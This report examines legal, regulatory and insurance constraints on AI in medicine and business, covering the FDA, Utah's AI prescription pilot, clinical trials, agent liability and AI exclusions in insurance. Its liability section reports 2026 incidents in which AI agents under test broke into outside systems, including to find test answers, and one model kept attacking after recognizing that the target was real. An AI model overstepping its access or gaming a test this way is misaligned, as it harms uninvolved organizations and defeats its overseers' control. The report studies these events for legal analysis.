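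Some software that advises doctors is exempt from this review under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, it must advise a health professional, who must be able to check the reasons for the advice without relying mainly on the software. Software that analyzes medical images does not qualify. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed how it applies the exemption to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate.

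The same model can therefore be exempt from FDA device regulation when it advises a doctor but not when it advises a patient. The exemption makes sense if the doctor checks the advice. If she is busy and accepts it with little scrutiny, her patients are relying on a model the FDA hasn't reviewed.

Doctronic's system deals with patients directly, so it does not fit the exemption for doctors' software. Utah cannot waive federal law, but the FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot thus depends partly on the FDA's position, which a later commissioner could change.

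Updates are also difficult because the FDA clears a particular version of a product, while AI companies revise theirs constantly. A significant change normally requires a new submission. Since 2022, a maker has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device, which lists the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new submission. This works well for retraining an X-ray reader on images from new scanners, but less well for a product built on a general-purpose model, because the supplier may replace the model within months with one that behaves differently in ways nobody listed in advance.

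### Licenses in Utah and Illinois

Federal law allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law", and the states decide who gets a license. Utah has not licensed Doctronic's AI. A licensed doctor's name appears on every renewal, even though the doctor may never have met the patient.

Illinois took almost the opposite approach to mental health. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and, with the client's consent, for tasks such as transcribing sessions. They may not let AI talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions independently. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Hooper Lundy, a health law firm, calls the act one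 of the first explicit bans of its kind.

The Illinois ban is a non-technical constraint because it applies whatever trials show. There is some evidence that AI therapy can help. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders, in a trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. After four weeks, symptoms among users with depression had fallen by 51% on average, considerably more than among people on a waiting list. But staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger, and the comparison was an easy one because people on the waiting list received no treatment.

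Supporters of the ban have reason to worry about unsupervised use, since lawsuits allege that chatbots have contributed to self-harm. But the ban covers services that offer therapy, and probably not general chatbots that people turn to for comfort. It may therefore block a carefully tested product while leaving people with an untested one. Utah's 2025 law permits mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits their use of personal information.

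### Who pays for the software

A lawful product can still have no customers if insurers won't pay for it. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, mostly pays for the services of doctors and other listed professionals. A clinic that buys software to help its doctors usually has to pay for it out of the same fee it received before.

One exception is IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized in 2018 to examine photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and give a result without a specialist. Clinics have been able to bill for such exams under a dedicated code since 2021. But in a 2023 study of US insurance claims, Wu and colleagues counted only about 15,000 claims under the code by mid-2023, although more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. Authorization and a billing code were evidently not enough for wide use, perhaps because clinics still had to buy cameras and reorganize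 visits.

Doctronic mostly avoids the payment problem by charging patients directly, at $4 per renewal according to news reports at launch. Charging patients directly for more expensive services would leave out people who cannot pay. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* notes that the US health department invited comments until February 2026 on how payment changes could speed up adoption of clinical AI. A separate fee for each AI reading would help useful products, but it would also reward clinics for running software on patients who don't need it.

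### Trials in working clinics

Utah officials partly relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care visits when they approved the pilot, according to Medical Economics (2026). The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study provides little evidence about renewals, which require someone to notice when a drug the patient already takes is no longer suitable. It also compared the AI's answers with clinicians' decisions and did not track patient outcomes.

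*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports a better test, covering 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Researchers at Penda and OpenAI randomly assigned clinicians to work with or without an AI tool that read the electronic record during the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at the tool's advice when the signal was red, but they still made the decision.

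Independent doctors then reviewed a random sample of the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The effect on patients was less clear. In the AI group, 3.8% later reported not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The reviewers worked from written notes, so if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, their care could have looked better than it was. The study is good evidence that AI can catch mistakes in an ordinary clinic, but it does not show that the AI could work alone.

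Kristina Lång of Lund University led a larger trial, MASAI, which randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to mammogram screening with or without AI. The software rated each woman's risk, and one radiologist instead of the usual two read the lower-risk images, which cut readings by 44%. Final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 reported that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women surfaced between screening rounds with AI and 1.76 without it. Such cancers are a sign of what screening missed. The trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse, but the difference was too small to prove that it was better. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the result supports replacing the second reader but does not show whether software can replace both.

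Doctors who rely on AI every day may also become a weaker check on it over time. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomized, so a change in patients or workloads could explain the drop.

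### Blame for following AI and for ignoring it

A doctor risks overruling AI that was right, but she may also have to explain why she trusted AI that was wrong. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein and colleagues tested how jurors might react by asking 1,334 US adults to read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The accounts otherwise differed only in whether the radiologist had used AI and what it had found. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

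| Missed condition | No AI | AI also missed it | AI found it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brain bleed | 56.3% | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 65.2% | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Ignoring a correct AI finding raised the share by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer, compared with using no AI. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, the share was slightly lower than without AI, though that difference could be due to chance. The lopsided liability risk in this experiment gives a radiologist a reason to act on every alarm, including false ones that lead to unnecessary scans and biopsies.

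Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. Those who knew that half of its alarms were false were less inclined to blame the radiologist for overruling it, at least in the brain-bleed case. Defense lawyers will presumably want to present such figures in court. However, the participants read a short summary alone, while real jurors hear experts and discuss the case.

The experiment did not include a doctor who harms a patient by acting on a false alarm. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) came closer to that case in a study of 2,000 US adults, who judged doctors' decisions about a drug dose. When the AI advised standard care, participants considered accepting the advice more reasonable than rejecting it. Doctors who rejected advice to depart from standard care gained no comparable protection. Jurors may be more accepting of doctors who rely on AI than many doctors expect.

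In Utah the division of responsibility is less certain, because the named doctor may not have made any decision about the patient. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, and the state requires companies in its prescribing pilots to carry such insurance or insure themselves. But the company's terms of service originally stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office called for removing the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals from the cap. The state now prohibits companies in the pilots from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. Mello says courts have not yet decided whether a company like Doctronic has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

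### Whether the rules cost lives

Twenty-four of Utah's 29 counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review's preliminary estimate is that the number of primary care doctors per person fell 14% between 2020 and 2024. People who run out of medicine and cannot get an appointment may stop taking it. For them, the alternative to an AI renewal is often no renewal, so a rule that requires a doctor's decision protects them from AI mistakes when the greater danger is going without medicine.

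Supporters of the pilot often cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles to getting a prescription, including its cost. If both figures were right, these obstacles would cause 37,500 deaths a year nationally and around 375 in Utah, which has about 1% of the population. Automatic renewal could prevent only the deaths that occurred because a prescription was not renewed.

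The 125,000 figure may be too high, because people who take their medicine reliably tend to be healthier in other ways. The Coronary Drug Project, a heart-disease trial, reported on this question in 1980. Among men given a placebo, 15% of those who took at least 80% of their pills died within five years, compared with 28% of those who took fewer. The pills had no active ingredient, so the gap must reflect other differences between the men.

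There is better evidence that AI can bring care to people who would otherwise miss it. Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a US trial with 164 young people who had diabetes and were due for an eye examination. Everyone offered an AI examination at their regular clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. No specialist had to confirm the AI's result, and requiring one would probably have removed much of the benefit. The trial measured completed examinations, not saved eyesight, which would take a much longer trial to measure.

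Opponents reply that a shortage of doctors can be eased without AI. Utah has already extended prescribing powers to more nurse practitioners, pharmacists and physician assistants. Doctors can also save two hours a day by renewing long-term prescriptions annually, according to an American Medical Association article cited in Doctronic's own proposal. Year-long prescriptions would spare stable patients several renewals, but they would not help patients who have no doctor to write them.

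The case for loosening the rules is therefore strongest for narrow tasks where delay does harm and a mistake is easy to catch, such as eye screening or renewing a cholesterol drug. It is weaker for blood thinners, where a wrong renewal can cause a fatal bleed. Utah could settle much of the argument by offering the service to a random half of patients whose prescriptions are about to lapse, then comparing how many in each half keep taking their medicine and how many are hospitalized.

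## Who pays when an AI agent causes damage

Waymo needed permits to carry passengers in California, and Doctronic needed an agreement with Utah to renew prescriptions. But an American company generally needs no permission to have an AI agent place its orders or edit its databases. The main legal check on such agents is liability, and courts have only begun to work out how it applies.

Several break-ins by AI agents made this question urgent in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. California alleges that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own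 test runs. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations and, in the most serious case, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had found a fourth case by September, according to Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026).

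The break-ins were technical failures, because a professional security tester who attacked strangers' computers would be failing at the job. The uncertainty about who pays for the damage is a non-technical constraint, because courts have settled rules for careless employees but few for software that acts on its own.

### Developer, deploying business, user and victim

The developers were running their own models in the 2026 break-ins, so they are the obvious parties to sue. But Anthropic blamed its incidents partly on a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that provided the tests, about whether the models could reach the internet. A court could divide the loss between Anthropic and Irregular.

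More parties could be liable when a business uses an agent. Suppose a clerk at a wholesaler tells the agent that manages its orders to delete duplicates. The agent also cancels genuine orders in a supplier's system, which costs the supplier $300,000 in sales. The supplier could blame the developer for the agent's mistake, the wholesaler for giving it too much access, or the clerk for a vague instruction. An employer normally pays for a clerk's carelessness, so the main dispute is between the wholesaler and the developer.

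If the wholesaler's contract with the supplier covers the loss, the supplier may be able to recover without proving that anyone was careless. The wholesaler will then want its money back from the developer, but the developer's terms may prevent this. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes terms of service, Anthropic's consumer terms make users fully responsible for what Claude does on their behalf. Business software contracts often cap the seller's liability at the fees the customer has paid. If the wholesaler had paid $20,000, such a cap would leave it with $280,000 of the loss. The supplier never agreed to the developer's terms, so those terms would not normally stop it from suing the developer directly.

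Anthropic has told investors that its liability caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" when an autonomous agent causes harm. It also considers the law unsettled on whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and on when those actions legally bind the business that deployed the agent, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Companies have reason to list every conceivable risk before selling shares, since investors can sue over omissions. Risks take up 93 of 335 pages in the version of its investor document that Anthropic published in October, as Ortutay notes in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). The warning is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic expects to lose such cases, but the legal questions it lists are open.

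### The cost of a precaution and the size of the harm

If the supplier or a hacked company sues for negligence, the defendant may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) answer that courts require the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not the exact way it happened. They cite cases including *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, decided by Britain's highest court in 1963. Post Office workers had left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The boy won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

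By the same reasoning, a developer need only foresee that an agent might enter systems without authorization. Anthropic could more easily dispute that it could foresee this in April 2026, when its earliest incidents occurred, than in any test after July 21, when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. California argues that OpenAI could foresee even that attack, because it tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

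American courts sometimes judge care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

B < P × L

Anthropic's review allows a rough version of this calculation. It found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or one in every 47,002. Suppose that each incident cost the victim $500,000 in investigation and repairs, a figure invented for this example. The expected loss per run was then:

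P × L = $500,000 ÷ 47,002 ≈ $10.64

Anthropic acknowledged that checking internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. If automated checks cost $2 per run and stopped 80% of incidents, they would avoid about $8.50 of expected loss, so skipping them would be negligent under the formula. If the same protection required a person to watch every run and cost $40 per run, skipping it would not be negligent.

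The result depends heavily on how often an incident turns into a disaster. If one incident in 500 did $1 billion of damage, the average loss per incident would rise to about $2.5 million, and the human monitor would avoid about $42.50 of expected loss per run, slightly more than it costs. At one incident in 5,000, the monitor would avoid about $12. Nobody has good data on which rate is closer to the truth, so competent experts could disagree in court about whether a careful developer would have hired the monitor. The formula also uses the risk a careful company would have estimated in advance, and Anthropic learned its incident rate only by looking back.

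A victim who proves carelessness can still receive nothing, because negligence law mainly compensates people for injuries and damaged property and often denies claims for purely financial loss. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents from their homes, local businesses sued for lost income, and the California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019. The supplier's claim for lost sales might fail for the same reason. A company whose data an agent copied has a similar problem, since its files are intact and most of its costs are for investigators, lawyers and new security.

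### Proving a defect and a cause

Product liability fits the Hugging Face attack poorly, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and had not sold them. It fits the case of the wholesaler's agent better, if a court accepts that such software is a product.

Lawsuits over chatbots have gone furthest on this question. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose 14-year-old son had killed himself bring product liability claims against the companion chatbot company Character.AI over the design of its app. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury or appeals court decided the claims.

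The supplier would also have to prove the defect, and a wrongly canceled order doesn't prove one, just as a missed cancer doesn't. In many US states the supplier would need to show that a safer design was practical, such as one that asked the clerk for confirmation before canceling orders in another company's system. The best evidence would be the developer's test results and earlier customer complaints, both of which the developer holds.

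The cause of the damage can also be hard to prove. The cancellations might have come from the model, the wholesaler's settings, the clerk's wording or a misleading document that the agent read. Running the agent again may not identify the cause, since the same model can respond differently to the same instruction. Some victims do not know that they have a claim. The first two organizations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had made only 27 of those incidents public.

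When a chatbot user harms himself, the parties dispute how much his own decisions caused the harm. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. OpenAI replied that he had broken its terms of use and that his misuse of the product had contributed to his death. A jury that accepted this argument could reduce or refuse compensation even if it thought the chatbot was badly designed.

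### Treating software like an employee

An employer must pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer itself was careful. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, so that a company would be liable for its software as it is for its employees. Any other rule, Schneier argues, would reward companies for replacing people with AI, because they could disclaim responsibility for the software's mistakes but not for an employee's.

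In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The decision does not bind other courts, but few judges are likely to find the argument persuasive.

Employment rules are harder to apply to an agent that does something nobody asked for. An employer pays because its employee did something wrong, but US agency law treats a computer program as a tool, which has no legal duty to be careful. Employers also often escape liability when an employee abandons the job for a private purpose, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be for software.

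A 2025 California law prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Victims must still prove that carelessness or a defect caused the harm.

A German court reached a similar result for published text in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google could not rely on the defense that users can check the answers themselves, because the court regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. That figure is too high because not every search produces a summary, but even a small fraction of it would expose Google to many claims. The ruling is most useful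 to people defamed by a summary, and less useful to the wholesaler's supplier, whose complaint is about an agent's actions in another company's system.

### Hacking laws and intent

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, might help victims of the 2026 break-ins recover financial losses that negligence law tends to leave out. A victim whose losses reach $5,000 within a year can sue for the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. However, the Act's main provisions require someone to have intentionally entered a computer without authorization, and it does not allow claims for negligent software design.

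Anthropic's staff believed their tests had no internet connection, so they did not intend to enter anyone's systems. But Claude Opus 4.7 recognized during its runs that the company it was attacking was real, and it continued. It is unsettled whether software can have intent in the legal sense, or whether its developer would be responsible for that intent.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, is testing the issue in a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI in September. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission, and that OpenAI's employees either knew or were willfully blind (deliberately avoided finding out). It cites OpenAI's decision to disable the models' cyber guardrails and give them tasks that they could not solve as intended. Knowledge or willful blindness is more than carelessness, and the group will need internal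 records to prove it. Lotz reports that the group is seeking a court order to change OpenAI's practices, so a victory would not compensate Hugging Face.

### Europe's new product rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive makes part of this easier for victims. It applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but not carelessness. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when judging whether it is defective. A company cannot use its terms of service to escape this liability.

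Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can also ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court makes the same presumption if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

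Another presumption helps claimants when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They then need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, which is an advantage in countries whose courts normally demand near-certainty. The company can try to rebut each presumption. In most countries it can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defense that may matter a great deal for AI.

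The largest gap is that only individuals can claim under the directive, and they cannot claim for purely financial loss. The table shows how these limits apply to harm from a defective agent.

| Harm | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|
| An agent changes a prescription and the patient falls ill | Yes |
| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Yes, for material losses such as recovery costs |
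| An agent sends a consumer's savings to the wrong account | No, the loss is purely financial |
| An agent deletes a supplier's business records | No, the data are professional and the victim is a company |

Hugging Face would get no compensation under these rules. A developer also has a defense if it never put the product on the market, which would probably cover a model still in testing.

A second law, the AI Liability Directive, might have narrowed the gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, such as negligence. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems. Claimants would still have had to prove a company's fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output. Businesses could also have used the directive, for any type of loss that their national law recognized. The Commission withdrew the proposal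 in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

In October 2026, the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn proposal for AI liability rules, as Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, wanted a new act that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology work, has also called the AI Act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

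The AI Act gives regulators strong powers to demand information from developers and fine them, but a fine does not compensate the company whose systems an agent entered. The disagreement also crosses party lines. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, names the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

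### Lawsuits in place of new rules in the United States

The Trump administration has favored liability over new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, argue that existing liability law would be more effective. This approach has the advantage that officials do not have to predict every way an agent might fail. But it relies on laws that victims of AI agents have hardly used, and legal experts told Eastland that those laws may be too weak. In October the president's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but it did not specify what would happen if they failed to do so.

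Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, rejects the idea that agents "break loose" on their own, and has suggested that an agent's developers or the users who instruct it would be liable. He has also asked whether an innocent user should pay for damage nobody foresaw, a question that applies to the wholesaler in the example.

Some members of Congress want clearer rules. In autumn 2026, a bipartisan group of senators called for civil and criminal liability for both makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. This would put more pressure on businesses like the wholesaler to supervise their agents. A House Democrat separately drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The bill focuses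 on developers, who have more control over how a model behaves.

States have moved faster by suing under existing laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over harm to ChatGPT users. Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September the state also asked the court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. If the court agreed, it would be using a liability case to regulate the company's AI development.

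California sued in November over Hugging Face and other incidents, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the technical report and the independent report it had published. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be:

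80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

This penalty is trivial for OpenAI, though a court could count violations differently, for example by the number of people the company misled. California is also seeking OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations, restitution and an order to end the practices. The order could matter most, because it would affect how OpenAI tests every later model.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents draws attention away from the managers who decided how to test them. This is persuasive for the break-ins, since people at OpenAI chose to remove safeguards and people at Anthropic and Irregular failed to check an internet connection. It is less helpful when a business has taken every sensible precaution and its agent still does damage, because someone must bear the loss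 even though no one was at fault.

### Deterred businesses and unpaid victims

Unclear liability law can deter companies from using agents that would benefit them. Suppose the agent saves the wholesaler $60,000 a year, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $20 million claim. The expected cost of a claim is $20,000 a year, so the agent is worth using on average. But the claim would bankrupt the wholesaler, and its owner may sensibly refuse to use the agent if she can't find out whether she would have to pay or whether an insurer would cover her. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability would also deter companies if they had no practical way to manage the risk. They propose registering each agent to an identified person or company, which would at least let a victim know whom to sue.

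There is little sign so far that companies in general are pulling back from AI agents. Eastland reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are using them in a growing range of operations. The law may still be deterring smaller companies and riskier uses, such as letting an agent move money, but adoption figures cannot show how many agents companies would have used under clearer rules.

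The opposite complaint is that unclear law favors developers, because victims bear their own losses until they win in court. Suppose the supplier has a 30% chance of recovering its $300,000 from the developer, and the case would cost $150,000. The expected recovery is only $90,000, and American litigants usually pay their own lawyers, so suing would not be worthwhile. The developer then pays nothing and has less reason to fix the fault. Hugging Face was in a stronger position than most victims. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defenses, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. A small supplier could expect little from a similar request.

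Both complaints can be right, because the uncertainty affects companies differently. A large developer can afford years of litigation, while a small business that deploys an agent may not survive one lawsuit. In his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. In the 2026 break-ins, the developers and their contractors clearly fit that description, since Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests. For the canceled orders, the answer depends on whether it would have been cheaper for the developer to add a confirmation step or for the wholesaler to restrict the agent's access.

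Legislators could write such a rule now, but having seen few accidents, they might make the wrong party liable. Courts could develop the rule from real cases, but this would be slow. The Tesla verdict came six years after the crash, and a ruling on the agents of 2026 might come after people have stopped using them.

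## Insurers that exclude AI from their policies

A business that cannot tell whether it would be liable for its AI agent's mistakes can try to insure against them. Until recently, many American companies had such insurance without asking for it, because their liability policies did not mention AI and insurers handled a claim involving AI like any other. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add standard wording that removes this cover.

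### Why a missing policy can stop a project

Many businesses need insurance before others will deal with them. Hospitals and ship owners usually promise their lenders that they will stay insured. Few people will serve as company directors without cover for lawsuits against them personally. Builders often have to prove they are insured when they bid for work, and the insurance broker Gallagher warns in *What construction companies should know* that an AI exclusion can affect their bids and their compliance with contracts. Governments sometimes require cover, as Utah does for AI prescribing unless the company insures itself.

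Insurers had covered terrorism without charging for it, but after the September 11 attacks they quickly began to exclude it. Airlines and property developers then could not meet the insurance conditions in their loans, which grounded commercial flights and halted major building projects until the government intervened, according to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They fear that a disaster involving AI could cause a similar withdrawal. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit from a larger market for AI insurance, but the events of 2001 do not depend on that forecast.

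### What the exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, drafts the forms on which most US insurers base their general liability policies. These policies cover claims for bodily injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. New Verisk forms exclude some or all of these claims when they arise out of generative AI. The broadest form excludes all three kinds, a narrower one excludes only defamation and similar wrongs, and another excludes injury and damage from a company's products or finished work.

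Suppose a builder asks a chatbot how much weight a deck must carry, gets a wrong answer, and the deck collapses during a party. If he had made the same mistake without AI, his policy would normally pay the injured guests, but under the broadest exclusion the insurer could refuse. The claim need only arise out of AI, as Rosanes (2026) notes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, so the exclusion could apply even if the rest of the job involved no AI, and it applies however accurate the chatbot generally is.

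General liability insurance would probably not have helped the wholesaler whose agent canceled a supplier's orders, because the supplier lost only money. Businesses insure against such claims with errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes. The insurer WR Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion for these policies and for directors' insurance. The exclusion applies to claims over any use or development of AI, and even over a failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

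### How far the exclusions have spread

In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its exclusion. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved more than 80% of AI exclusion forms.

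Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state filings and found 4,078 records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were already in force, Rosanes reports. Insurers prepared quickly, but the count doesn't measure how many businesses lost cover. The records are state-level, so one insurer's exclusion can appear many times, and an insurer with an approved form can still leave it off a policy. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

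Lam argues that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse some customers altogether. Evan Greenberg, who runs the insurer Chubb, says the industry never considered AI liability when it set its prices. He expects a mix of exclusions and separate AI policies (Hemenway, 2026, *Chubb CEO Greenberg*). John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, replies that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and that there have been very few claims so far. His colleague Nick Studer adds that for many losses, it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Studer's objection is serious because if most builders use AI somewhere in every job, an exclusion for anything arising out of AI could remove much of the cover they pay for.

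There is little sign that the exclusions have slowed the use of AI. In a 2026 survey by the software company ServiceTitan, 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% a year earlier. Many of them may not have read the new wording or reached their next renewal. If builders keep using AI without insurance for it, the exclusion prevents no accidents, and anyone injured has to seek compensation from a builder who may be unable to pay.

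### Insurers that sell AI cover

Other insurers sell coverage to fill this gap. According to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), Munich Re focuses on models that perform worse than expected, Armilla and parts of the Lloyd's of London market on false outputs, and Coalition on deepfake fraud. Trout and colleagues report limits of up to $50 million per policy, but say the largest companies will need 10 to 100 times as much. They describe current policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow.

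From January 2027, Cowbell will offer AI liability insurance to smaller US businesses that use agents. The policy applies when, for example, an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. It can pay for investigating the incident, recovering from it and replacing money that the agent sent to the wrong place. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) lists the outside claims that the policy covers, including discrimination, copyright infringement, injury and property damage. It doesn't list a supplier's lost sales, so the wholesaler would need to read the policy carefully.

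Before selling a policy, a careful insurer asks whether an AI agent only recommends actions or also carries them out, what it can access and who can stop it. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test the system as well. Evaluators would measure how often it fails at its normal work, then try to trick it into doing damage. The failure rate helps set the policy's price, because past claims are few and soon out of date.

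Suppose an agent handles 100,000 refund requests a year and makes a costly mistake in one of every 10,000, at $2,000 each. The expected loss is $20,000 a year. The insurer might add 50% because no person checks the payments, and another 20% in case many customers claim at once, which brings the total to $36,000. If it keeps a tenth of the premium as profit, the price is:

$36,000 ÷ (1 − 0.1) = $40,000

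If tests showed that a confirmation step would halve the mistakes, the premium would fall to $20,000. The business would then have a reason to add the step before anything went wrong.

### A thousand policies and one model

The allowance for many claims at once is the hardest part of the price to estimate. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the total has this average and standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical year strays from the average:

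Average = 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = $10 million

Standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million ≈ $3.1 million

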